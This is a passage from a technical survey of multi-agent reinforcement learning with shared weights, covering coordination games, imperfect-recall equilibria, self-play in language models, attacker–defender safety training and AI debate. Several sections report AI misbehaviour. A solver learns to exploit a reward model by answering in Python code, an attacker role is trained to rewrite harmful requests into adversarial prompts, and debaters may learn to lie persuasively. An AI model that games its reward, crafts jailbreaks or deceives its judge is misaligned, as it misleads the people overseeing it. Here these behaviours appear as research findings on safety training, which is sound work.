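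*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces algorithms designed to prevent this. They update the agents one at a time, and each update accounts for the changes already made to the other agents. In its idealized form, the procedure never lowers the team's expected reward. On simulated robots whose body parts acted as separate agents, these algorithms outperformed methods that shared weights, and the lead grew with the number of agents. The algorithms also use a different update rule from those methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights.

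### An exponential loss and how labels remove it

Kuba and colleagues also constructed a game in which that cost becomes extreme. An even number *n* of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. Separate policies can earn 1 every time. If all the agents follow one policy that chooses 0 with probability θ, the expected reward is

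$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$$

This is highest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. Two agents earn half the optimum, just as two people who each toss a coin get different sides half the time. Four agents earn an eighth of the optimum, and ten earn about 0.2%.

Most of this loss comes from the requirement that particular agents match. If any even split counted, ten agents tossing coins would succeed about 25% of the time. The reward depends on which agents are in which half, but the agents' inputs don't include that information. If each input included one extra bit indicating the agent's half, the policy "choose 0 in the first half and 1 in the second" would earn the full reward with the same shared weights. This is an example of Terry and colleagues' result that one policy that receives agent labels can reproduce any set of separate policies.

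Labels make a better policy possible, but training still has to find it. In the taxi game with labels, *p* and *q* can move separately, yet the expected gradient is zero at *p* = *q* = 0.5, so random variation between samples has to move the policy away from that point before the gradient helps. In the game with ten agents, a policy that starts at random earns a reward only once in 512 attempts on average, so even a labelled network may train for a long time before it gets a useful signal.

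Agents that share weights can take different roles without a label if their observations differ. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (2022) identifies a class of games in which sharing weights provably causes no loss in performance. Roughly, each agent in these games has its own local state, and swapping the agents along with their states leaves the dynamics and rewards unchanged. In the paper's example, agents must spread out to cover several landmarks, and because they start in different places, their positions can determine which agent goes where. Agents in language-model teams also usually have different observations, because the orchestrator writes each subagent a different assignment. The losses from sharing measured in such teams are far smaller than in the game of Kuba and colleagues.

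Giving copies different inputs recovers only part of the loss if those inputs don't settle who should do what. Emmons and colleagues describe two robots that both want a resource only one can use. Each robot privately has a high or low need, with equal probability, and the resource is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need. If both act cautiously, one gets the resource at random. If only one acts aggressively, it gets the resource, but if both do, they destroy it. The best plan for both robots to follow is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive one time in six when need is high. The paper's appendix values this plan at 4.28, but the payoffs as stated give 5.04. A plan that uses labels, with robot 1 aggressive whenever its need is high and robot 2 always cautious, is worth 5.25.

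### A team as one forgetful player

As in the earlier discussion of joint changes, a team can be treated as a single player. That player has what game theorists call imperfect recall, which means it forgets things it once knew. It makes the first copy's decision, forgets what that copy saw and did, and then makes the next copy's decision. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who must each choose heads or tails independently and who win or lose together. They can be treated as one player who chooses for Alice, then forgets that choice before choosing for Bob. Bridge partners, who each see only their own cards, fit the same description, and *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that earlier research used this equivalence to analyse bidding in bridge.

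*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) extends the description to software. Users may run many instances of one program in different places, and no instance has access to the others' observations. Tewolde and colleagues argue that it can still be useful to treat all the instances as a single agent.

The situations that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must use the same action probabilities throughout it. For copies of a neural network, identical contexts produce identical probabilities. A player is absentminded if it can pass through the same information set more than once in a single game. Taxis with identical inputs form an absentminded player, because the second decision looks exactly like the first. If the taxis have labels, the player they form is forgetful but not absentminded.

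A team that isn't absentminded always has an optimal deterministic policy, as Tewolde and colleagues note in their 2026 work on decision-making under imperfect recall. An absentminded team may need to randomize, as the unlabelled taxis do.

The player makes a fresh random draw at each decision. In some games it could do better by choosing a complete plan at random before the start and sticking to it. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) excludes such plans because the player would have to remember them. Among copies, the equivalent would be a shared random draw, which also made cooperation the better choice for an individual instance in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

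### Judging one decision at a time

A forgetful player can evaluate its policy from within the game. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an action by what the action causes. At each decision, the player asks whether it would gain by acting differently just this once, assuming it follows its usual policy at every other decision, including those that look the same. If it would never gain, the policy is a CDT equilibrium.

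To make this exact, take an information set *I* and an action *a*, and define

$$V(a) = \sum_{h \in I} P(h \mid \pi)\; U(\pi \mid h, a)$$

Here *h* runs over the decision points in *I*, and $P(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability that the game reaches *h* under the policy. $U(\pi \mid h, a)$ is the expected payoff of taking *a* at *h* and then returning to the policy. In a CDT equilibrium, every action the policy uses at *I* maximizes *V*.

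*V*(*a*), the sum of one-off effects described earlier, is the rate at which the expected payoff changes if the policy makes *a* slightly more probable everywhere in *I*. Shifting a little probability from action *b* to action *a* therefore changes the team's payoff at the rate *V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*). If no one-off change helps the instance, no small shift helps the team to first order, and vice versa.

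Points where no permitted small shift has a positive first-order effect are called first-order stationary points, or Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that these points are exactly the CDT equilibria. A gradient method that converges when run on the team's payoff therefore finds a CDT equilibrium, even though it doesn't compute what each instance would prefer. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an earlier result by Lambert, Marple and Shoham that links CDT equilibria to Nash equilibria. If separate players make the forgetful player's successive decisions, the CDT equilibria correspond to the Nash equilibria in which all those players use the same strategy.

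Under evidential decision theory (EDT), by contrast, an agent's present action is evidence of what it does in identical situations, so the player compares policies that change its behaviour at every decision in the information set together. As Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) set out in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, every optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but neither statement holds in reverse. The two equilibrium concepts coincide when there is no absentmindedness. If the player has only one information set, an EDT equilibrium is an optimal policy.

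### The absentminded driver

A standard example is a driver who passes several identical exits and cannot remember how many have gone by. Tewolde and colleagues use a version with three exits. The reward is 0 for leaving at either of the first two, 10 for leaving at the third, and 1 for driving past all three. The same rewards could arise if three copies of a language model handled a task in turn, each with the same prompt and no record of its position, and each had to either submit the work or pass it on.

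If the driver continues with probability *c* at each exit, the expected payoff is

$$U(c) = 10c^2(1-c) + c^3 = 10c^2 - 9c^3$$

Its slope is 20*c* − 27*c*², which is zero at *c* = 0 and at *c* = 20/27 (about 0.74). The second value is the optimum and gives a payoff of about 1.83. A driver who remembered the count would continue twice, then leave, and always get 10. Berker and colleagues call the ratio between the two payoffs the value of recall, and here it is about 5.5. For copies in a relay, labeling each copy with its position would raise the payoff by the same factor.

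The one-off test gives the same answer. The driver reaches the three exits with probabilities 1, *c* and *c*². Leaving pays only at the third, so *V*(leave) = 10*c*². Continuing at the first exit leads to an expected payoff of *c*(10 − 9*c*), continuing at the second leads to 10 − 9*c*, and continuing at the third pays 1. Weighting these by how often the driver reaches each exit gives

$$V(\text{continue}) = c(10-9c) + c(10-9c) + c^2 = 20c - 17c^2$$

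The difference between the two values is 20*c* − 27*c*², which is the slope of *U*. At *c* = 20/27 both values are about 5.49, so the driver has no reason to change any single decision.

At *c* = 0, the driver always leaves at the first exit and gets nothing. Continuing once wouldn't help, because the driver would then leave at the second exit and still get nothing, so this policy is also a CDT equilibrium. But if the driver continues with probability 0.1 at every exit, the expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.091. Any small joint increase in *c* helps, so the policy is a local minimum, and it is also the worst the team could do. The slope is still zero because the gain requires two decisions to change, which makes it proportional to *c*² rather than *c*. EDT rules out this policy because it compares changes to all the exits together.

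Training can spend a long time near such a point. With the single-weight policy of the earlier toy cases, a step size of 1 and an exact gradient, raising *c* to 10% takes roughly 250 steps from 1% and roughly 25,000 from 0.1%. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, and the policy may never produce the two successive continuations that would reveal the reward.

### Which equilibria training can reach

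Even when training reaches a peak, it may not be the highest one. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) showed that finding the best policy for a forgetful player is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Emmons and colleagues found that a single run of local search reached the best known shared strategy up to 93% of the time in small games with random payoffs, but as little as 24% of the time in harder games. Taking the best of ten runs raised the figure to at least 87%.

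Approximate equilibria are easier to find. Gradient descent can get close to a CDT equilibrium in reasonable time, though the number of steps grows as the allowed error shrinks. Very high precision appears to be hard even in small settings. Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, proved that finding a shared equilibrium for just two players with a common payoff is as hard as any problem in CLS, a class of continuous local-search problems with no known generally efficient method. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) shows that computing CDT equilibria exactly is still this hard without absentmindedness and with only two actions at each decision, so labels don't make the problem easy.

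In practice, gradient methods often do well. On Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of 61 problems, they reached the best possible payoff in the reported cases where a slower solver could confirm it. But the researchers also constructed problems in which these methods converge to policies arbitrarily far below the best one.

### When the two descriptions come apart

At the driver's optimum, each instance does its best given the others, and the team's reward is also at a peak. Someone who saw only the finished policy could not tell which of the two the training had aimed at. Knowing the rewards would not help either, because each instance gets the same reward as the team. As long as the two rewards never differed, an instance that tried to maximize its own would behave just like one that tried to maximize the team's.

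The descriptions differ at equilibria that are not peaks, such as the driver's at *c* = 0. The taxi game also has one if each group of passengers is so large that it needs both taxis. The team then earns 1 if the taxis pick the same group and 0 if they don't. Tossing a coin is still an equilibrium, because neither taxi alone can improve on an even chance of matching, but it earns only 0.5, the lowest payoff of any shared policy. A process that improved one instance at a time could therefore stay there, while any change would raise the payoff for a process that varied the shared policy, such as the evolution strategies described earlier.

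When the shared reward has several peaks, training can leave the team at a poor one. Suppose the taxis earn 3 if they both drive home, 1 if they both drive to work and nothing if they split up. If both always drive to work, neither can gain by changing alone, and the payoff also falls if both become slightly more likely to drive home. Only a large joint change would reach the better outcome. The team is then only at a local peak, and calling it an optimizer would overstate what training has achieved.

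The opposite separation occurs when the copies are not interchangeable and cannot tell which is which. Emmons and colleagues give a version of the taxi game in which Auto has a permit only for the workplace and Mobile only for the residential area. The team earns 2 if each goes where it has a permit, 0 if each goes to the other place, and 1 if both go to the same place. The expected payoff is therefore 1 + *p* − *q*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that Auto and Mobile go to the workplace. An unlabelled shared policy has *p* = *q*, so it always earns 1 on average. In the update, Auto's push toward the workplace and Mobile's push toward the residential area cancel. No change to the shared policy can raise the payoff, but retraining Auto alone could. The theorem does not apply here because it requires that swapping the taxis leave the payoffs unchanged. The policy is still a CDT equilibrium,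 because an instance that cannot tell which taxi it controls has no reason to prefer either destination.

The match between instance and team also depends on the common payoff. If each copy receives only its own reward, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, every instance can be doing its best while the team does badly. When a team faces an opponent, Emmons and colleagues' result still applies within the team if the opponent's strategy stays fixed, but there may be no stable outcome once both sides adapt. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) describe a footballer who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking. The shot fails unless both choices are the same. If the footballer always picks the same side, the goalkeeper learns to cover it. If the footballer randomizes, the choices differ half the time, and committing to one side would be better. Whatever strategies the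 two players use, at least one would do better by switching, so the game has no Nash equilibrium for training to find.

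## Self-play: one policy rewarded on both sides

In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards always add up to zero. If copies of one policy play both sides and each is credited with the total, every action gets zero credit, however well or badly the copies play. The team-reward update is therefore zero in every game, not just on average.

The own-reward update and the cross terms add up to the team-reward update, which is zero here. Crediting a copy's moves with its opponent's reward as well would therefore cancel the own-reward update, so training has to use the own-reward update alone. For this reason, *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate training objective for each seat, which is that seat's expected result against a copy of the current policy. The copy is treated as part of the environment, and the algorithm adds the updates from the two seats.

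A policy can improve in this way although its score against itself never changes. Suppose two copies each play either carefully or carelessly. Careful play beats careless play, and any other combination is a draw. If the first copy is careful with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the first copy's expected score is

$$p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q$$

A copy's expected score changes at the rate +1 with its own probability *p* of being careful and at the rate −1 with its opponent's. The own-reward update uses only the first rate, so it keeps raising *p* until both copies are always careful. Their average score is zero before, during and after training. The improvement would show only against a different opponent.

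### Why the update can go in circles

That game is transitive, meaning that if policy A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so all policies can be ranked by skill. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives rock-paper-scissors as the classic example of a game where no such ranking is possible.

Suppose a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, and a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Against a copy of the same policy, rock scores *s* − *p* on average, paper scores *r* − *s*, and scissors scores *p* − *r*. For simplicity, assume the policy's weights are these three probabilities. An update on one copy's own reward then changes each probability in proportion to the average score of its move.

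Self-play in rock-paper-scissors might start with a policy that slightly favours rock, playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Against this policy, rock scores 0 on average, paper 0.1 and scissors −0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the new policy is (0.40, 0.31, 0.29), which beats the old one by 0.002 points a game. As paper becomes more common, scissors starts to score well, and after that rock does. The policy circles the equal mix, the game's only Nash equilibrium, without getting closer to it.

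If the steps are very small, the path is an exact circle, because the squared distance from the equal mix changes at a rate proportional to the policy's score against itself, which is always zero. The update therefore can't be following the slope of any single score. Moving uphill would keep raising that score, but the score must be the same each time the path returns to its starting point.

With steps of 0.1, the policy slowly spirals outward from the equal mix. Each lap takes about 37 steps and increases the distance from that mix by about 70%, so after roughly three laps the policy stops using one of the moves. Every version narrowly beats the one before it, but the version after 27 steps loses to the starting policy by about 0.017 points a game.

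These numbers are a made-up example, but the pattern is well established. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) shows that in a basic class of two-player zero-sum games, the players' simultaneous gradients rotate around the equilibrium and conserve a quantity, as a physical system conserves energy. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) uses the same analogy to explain why many learning rules return to earlier states and drift away from equilibrium when they take discrete steps.

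*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes self-play as training on a sequence of objectives, each set by the current opponent, which changes with every update. Beating the latest version implies beating all the earlier ones only if the game is transitive. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) notes that in fully cyclic games, the opposite extreme, any gain against one opponent comes with losses against others. Poker and StarCraft reward skill but also contain strategic cycles, so self-play in such games can improve the policy overall while also cycling through strategies.

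### What to measure instead

Since a policy's score against itself says nothing, researchers need another measure of progress. One option is exploitability, which is how much the players could gain in total if each switched to its best reply while the other stayed put. If *A* is the table of the first player's payoffs and the players use strategies *p* and *q*, then

$$\text{Exploit}(p, q) = \max_i\,(Aq)_i - \min_j\,(p^\top A)_j$$

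The first term is the most the first player could get against *q*. The second is the least the first player could get with *p*, whatever the second player does. The difference is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. With two copies of the starting policy above, either copy could gain 0.1 by always playing paper, so the exploitability is 0.2. After one lap it is about 0.35. Self-play has made the policy easier to beat, even though each version beat the one before it.

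Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, used exploitability as a training reward. A nine-billion-parameter model read a payoff table, proposed strategies for both players at once, and earned more the closer the pair came to equilibrium. This replaces two opposed rewards with a single score to maximize. The model trained on tables with two or three moves per player. On tables with five, its success rate rose from 2% to an average of 37%, with training runs ranging from 14% to 58%. An attempt counted as a success if the best of four answers was close to equilibrium.

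Exploitability is easy to compute from a small table. In a long game or a negotiation in ordinary language, computing it requires finding the best reply to the policy, which can be as hard as the original training problem. Researchers then usually test the policy against its own past versions or against outside opponents. Tests against past versions reveal circling only if they include old enough versions. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each version beats the one before it, so comparing only those two would always suggest progress.

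### Past opponents, averages and leagues

The simplest remedy for circling is to save past versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and use them as opponents. The current policy's expected score against a frozen checkpoint is a single quantity with a gradient, so training has an ordinary objective again. One checkpoint isn't enough. In rock-paper-scissors, training against only the starting policy would lead to always playing paper, which any opponent could learn to beat. Training against a large pool of past versions leaves fewer such weaknesses.

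Another remedy is to average over past play. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy circles the equal mix of moves, so a player that picks a random version from one full lap before each game plays the three moves equally often. Fictitious play, a classical learning method, builds on this idea by having each player repeatedly choose its best reply to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. *Piecewise Linear Hamiltonian Flows Associated to Zero-Sum Games* (2010) notes that this converges to the Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. The average has to be over behaviour, because averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't generally average what they do.

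AlphaZero and OpenAI Five made different choices about which copies to update. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, used the latest version of one network on both sides. The network trained on both sides' moves, learning to imitate the results of a search and to predict the winner. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, played about 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. Training updated only the current weights.

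AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for StarCraft II, trained a league of agents. Its main agents learned to beat the whole league, including frozen copies of past players. Other agents, called exploiters, learned to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Because each learning agent updated only its own weights, an exploiter could specialize in one narrow attack without training the same habit into the main agents.

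### SPIRAL: a language model in both seats

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models that also had to reason in words. It tested whether playing simple games would make a model better at mathematics and science questions without training on any. The games were tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a negotiation over resources.

The training program first chooses one of the three games. The same model plays both sides, with a prompt on each turn specifying which player it is. It writes its reasoning and then a move. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. The program subtracts a baseline from each player's result and updates the shared weights on everything both players wrote. The main experiments ran for 400 steps, with 128 samples per step.

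The baseline is a running average of past results, kept separately for every game *G* and seat *p*:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\, b_{G,p} + 0.05\, R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. Its baseline settles near 0.4, and the second player's near −0.4. A win then gives the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second player, who has the harder seat, an advantage of 1.4. A loss gives them −1.4 and −0.6 respectively. A single baseline for both players would be zero, because their results cancel, so every win would have an advantage of 1 and every loss −1.

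Since the seat does not depend on the move, the separate baselines only reduce noise. In an ablation without any baseline, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within the first 200 steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With the separate baselines, the reasoning stayed long and scores rose. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients, but the ablation is weaker evidence for that explanation than for the baselines' effect. In the 70–30 example, the average squared credit falls only from 1 to 0.84, so roles would have to be much more uneven for noise reduction alone to make a dramatic difference.

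The main result was that training on the games also improved performance on other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, rose from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Training only on Kuhn Poker raised its average to 43.4%. Training it to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised the average to 39.7%, a smaller gain than from self-play. Models that had already had further training also gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model already trained for mathematical reasoning rose from 60.4% to 61.8%.

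Fixed opponents worked less well than self-play. Training against random moves collapsed, while training against fixed language models helped at first and then levelled off. A model trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite raised its win rate against that opponent from 0% to 62.5%, but improved less at general reasoning than the self-play model did. Liu, Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to exploit one opponent. They also report that the self-play model won between 50% and 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, which they interpret as a sign that its opponent remained challenging. That result alone can't rule out the model cycling through strategies without improving overall. Its results against an outside opponent, the stronger Gemini-2.0-Flash, are better evidence. The self-play model won 59.5% of those games, averaged over three training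 games and three unfamiliar ones, compared with 18.7% for the untrained model.

A later experiment casts some doubt on how reliably the reasoning gains reproduce. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL with its published code, and the trained model scored 45% on the AMC-23 mathematics competition, down from 50% before training. SPIRAL originally reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test. Feng and colleagues point out that a reward for winning doesn't distinguish general reasoning from tricks that work in one game. In their own method, another language model judges how abstract the reasoning is, and wins that rely on game-specific rules of thumb earn less credit. This method raised the AMC-23 score to 60%, but it partly rewards the judge's opinion instead of the game's result.

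### Stalled self-play and synthesized games

Self-play can also stop improving a policy before it plays well. Wang, Luo and colleagues found this in *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which studied games built on open-ended conversation, such as tricking an opponent into saying a secret word. After exploring briefly, the copies settled into similar habits and nearly every game ended the same way. If the first player always wins, its baseline approaches 1 and the second player's approaches −1, so both advantages are close to zero and the weights stop changing. In a negotiation game, rewards and game length rose normally during training while the models' win rate against an outside opponent fell.

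The proposed remedy keeps a fast-moving baseline and a slow one for each role. If the two are close and the outcomes vary little, the method treats training as stalled. It then compares the common outcome with the highest value the fast baseline has reached, and rare outcomes with the lowest. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged a 32.4% win rate against three commercial models in the negotiation game, compared with 16.8% under SPIRAL's method.

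The correction changes what training rewards, because this baseline depends on how the game ended. In effect, both players get a bonus for an unusual result, whichever of them wins. This encourages variety, and it means the two copies' rewards are no longer strictly opposed while the correction is active.

Another limit is the supply of games. Li and colleagues had language models write new ones. Fixed code handled the rewards and hidden information, so a faulty rule could not break the zero-sum scoring. A model from a different family also wrote its own version of each game from the same description. If the two versions ever produced different outcomes, the program rejected the game. This added 26 games, along with hundreds of variants, to SPIRAL's three.

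With so many variants, each comes up rarely, so a separate running average for each is based on few results. SPIRAL's baseline was unstable in this setting. Scores peaked early, usually within 40 steps, and then fell well below their starting level for most of the run. Li and colleagues replaced that baseline with one that combines results from the current batch with a prediction based on the game's rules, its size and the player's seat.

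In their experiments, most of Qwen3-4B-Base's gain in reasoning came from imitating a larger model's games. Imitation raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then added 2.4 points with the new baseline, but only 0.2 with SPIRAL's. For two of the four models tested, self-play with the new baseline added less than a point.

### When both rewards fall on the same output

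The learning signal can also vanish because of how a program groups its rewards. Nie and colleagues proved this for a version of self-play that uses GRPO, which compares each output with others in a group. In their setting, one output contains a complete plan for both sides of a game. The signal vanishes if the designer scores that output once as the first player, with reward *r*, and once as the second, with reward −*r*, and puts both scores into the same group.

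The average of such a group is exactly zero. Every output then receives two advantages of equal size and opposite sign, and both multiply the same gradient. Suppose that one output scores 1 as the first player and another scores 0.5. The group's rewards are 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.79, so the contributions of the two outputs are

$$\begin{aligned} 1.26\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1) - 1.26\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1) &= 0 \\ 0.63\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2) - 0.63\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2) &= 0 \end{aligned}$$

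The cancellation is exact for every sample, so a larger group doesn't help. Only GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy remains, and it provides no information about the game.

Ordinary self-play avoids this because the two players produce different outputs. If one copy plays rock and the other plays paper, the update makes paper more likely and rock less likely. The rewards still add up to zero, but each multiplies a different gradient. This is why SPIRAL works even though it uses one set of weights and exactly opposite rewards. Nie and colleagues limit their theorem accordingly, and they built their exploitability reward partly to avoid the problem.

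### Challengers and solvers

The two sides can do different jobs. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has one model write instructions and then follow them. A special prompt puts the model in the role of challenger, where it tries to write instructions that it will handle badly as the solver. The solver receives only the instruction, and a separate reward model scores its answers.

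For each instruction, the solver writes several answers. The solver's advantage is an answer's score minus the average for that instruction. The challenger's reward is the negative of that average, so harder instructions give it a higher reward. If the solver averages 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three instructions, the challenger's advantages are −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The program adds the two roles' losses and makes one update to the shared weights.

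A challenger can lower the solver's score by writing something impossible or meaningless, and a solver can raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the reward model. Some runs degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python code, whether or not that was helpful. In response, Kuba, Gu and colleagues had the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added this rating to both players' rewards. They report that training could then continue effectively without limit.

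With this change, the stable version of the method is no longer zero-sum. The two sides still compete, but they share an interest in a higher quality rating. The opposed parts of their rewards cancel in the total and the quality rating remains, so an update on the team reward would now push the policy toward better exchanges.

Another language model compared answers from trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the original model's answers. An unchanged model would win a third of the time and tie or lose the rest. Self-play without training data won 40.1% of the time with purely opposed rewards and 40.6% with the quality rating, while conventional reinforcement learning on existing instructions won 40.9%. The quality rating made more difference when self-play started from the conventionally trained model. The win rate then rose to 43.1% with the rating and fell to 40.0% without it.

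### Attackers and defenders

Safety training is a natural use for opposed roles. Developers often search for prompts that make a model behave harmfully and then train the model on them, but by then the search is out of date because it targeted the model as it was before that training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as attacker and defender at the same time. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender responds, and a classifier judges the result. The defender is rewarded both for avoiding harm and for answering harmless requests, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

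If the game between attacker and defender reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender provably responds safely to every possible prompt, as judged by the reward model. The proof assumes that a bare refusal scores zero. The defender can then guarantee a score of at least zero by always refusing, so its equilibrium score can't be negative. At equilibrium the attacker is using the prompts that are worst for the defender, so no other prompt can bring the score below zero.

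The guarantee holds only if the reward model is right and training reaches the equilibrium, which updating each role on its own reward may not do. In the experiments, self-play reduced harmful responses but did not eliminate them. On one set of adversarial prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses 74% of the time before training. Training it only as a defender against fixed prompts reduced this to 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%. Both versions also learned from ordinary examples of helpful answers. Self-play without those examples reduced harmful responses to 27%, but the model's score for general helpfulness fell from 36.9% to 21.0%, compared with 38.1% when the examples were included.

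Training against each other also kept both roles' behavior varied. An attacker trained against a frozen defender came to rely on a narrow set of approaches, while the self-play attacker kept using many. The program compared each role's results only with other results from the same role, as in SPIRAL. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found this critical for one model to learn from opposite rewards.

### What the shared weights learn

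Opposed rewards can cancel out in training when both players share weights. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose two copies of one policy play, each choosing heads with probability 0.8. The first copy would do better with more heads and the second with fewer. If the copies have identical inputs, their rewards push the shared probability equally in opposite directions. The policy therefore stays at 0.8 on average, and the second copy keeps losing more often than it wins.

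Once each input includes the player's role, the first copy can become more likely to choose heads while the second becomes less likely to. Their strategies may then cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but they can learn. Rock-paper-scissors needs no role label because both players have the same aim, which is to beat the other's move. When the roles have different aims, shared weights can serve both only by learning behaviour that depends on the role.

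Attacker–defender self-play therefore trains one set of weights to write better adversarial prompts when instructed to attack, and to handle such prompts better when instructed to defend. The safety guarantee covers only the defender role. Similarly, SPIRAL's training rewards the model for winning as whichever player the prompt assigns it to be, so the update as a whole can't be described as training a preference for one particular player to win.

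Some reasoning habits help in both roles, so the rewards for each role reinforce them. A language model classified the written reasoning in SPIRAL and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of game records late in training and in 71% of the trained model's solutions to mathematics problems. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. Opposed rewards can thus strengthen a general method of reasoning in the shared weights while training the model to use it for whichever side the prompt assigns. In debate, where two copies argue and a judge picks the winner, the prompt also assigns each copy a position to defend.

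## Debate: two copies argue and a judge decides

People can't reliably train an AI system by grading its answers if they can't tell which answers are good. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two agents argue in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues suggested running both agents on the same weights, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute.

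"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who saw only "Alaska" couldn't know whether a better destination existed. After the debate, the judge can decide by checking how long a passport takes, without comparing every destination on every point. After training, developers can ask for an answer without running the debate.

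### Winning and being right

Each debater's reward depends on winning, while the designers want the winning answer to be true. A toy model shows how the two are related. Suppose two copies answer a yes-or-no question, the first truthfully with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. If they disagree, the judge picks the true answer with probability *j*. If they agree, a coin toss decides the winner. The first copy's chance of winning is then

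$$u(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(p - q)$$

The own-reward update raises *p* if *j* is above one half and lowers it if *j* is below. With *j* = 0.6 and both copies starting at 50% truthful, the winning answer is true 55% of the time at first, and this rises toward 100% with training. With *j* = 0.4, it starts at 45% and falls toward zero. In both cases, each copy wins half its debates throughout training.

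In this procedure, the shared weights receive only the sum of the updates from the two debaters, and the truth affects that sum only through the judge's verdicts.

### What has to hold for winning to serve truth

In real debates *j* isn't fixed, because the debaters learn to persuade. The proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they call an empirical question. Human judges may stick to what they already believed or fail to follow the argument. Training also has to settle near an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both copies become honest, lose the ability to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again.

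"AI safety via debate" tested the game on images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The debaters chose pixels by search and were not trained, so the experiment tested only the rules of the game.

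In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a language-model judge, again without training the debaters. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its objections without verifying them.

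### Arguing about short stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate hard multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Both copies could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each copy gave an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then a second speech that could respond to it. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, picked a side and gave its confidence.

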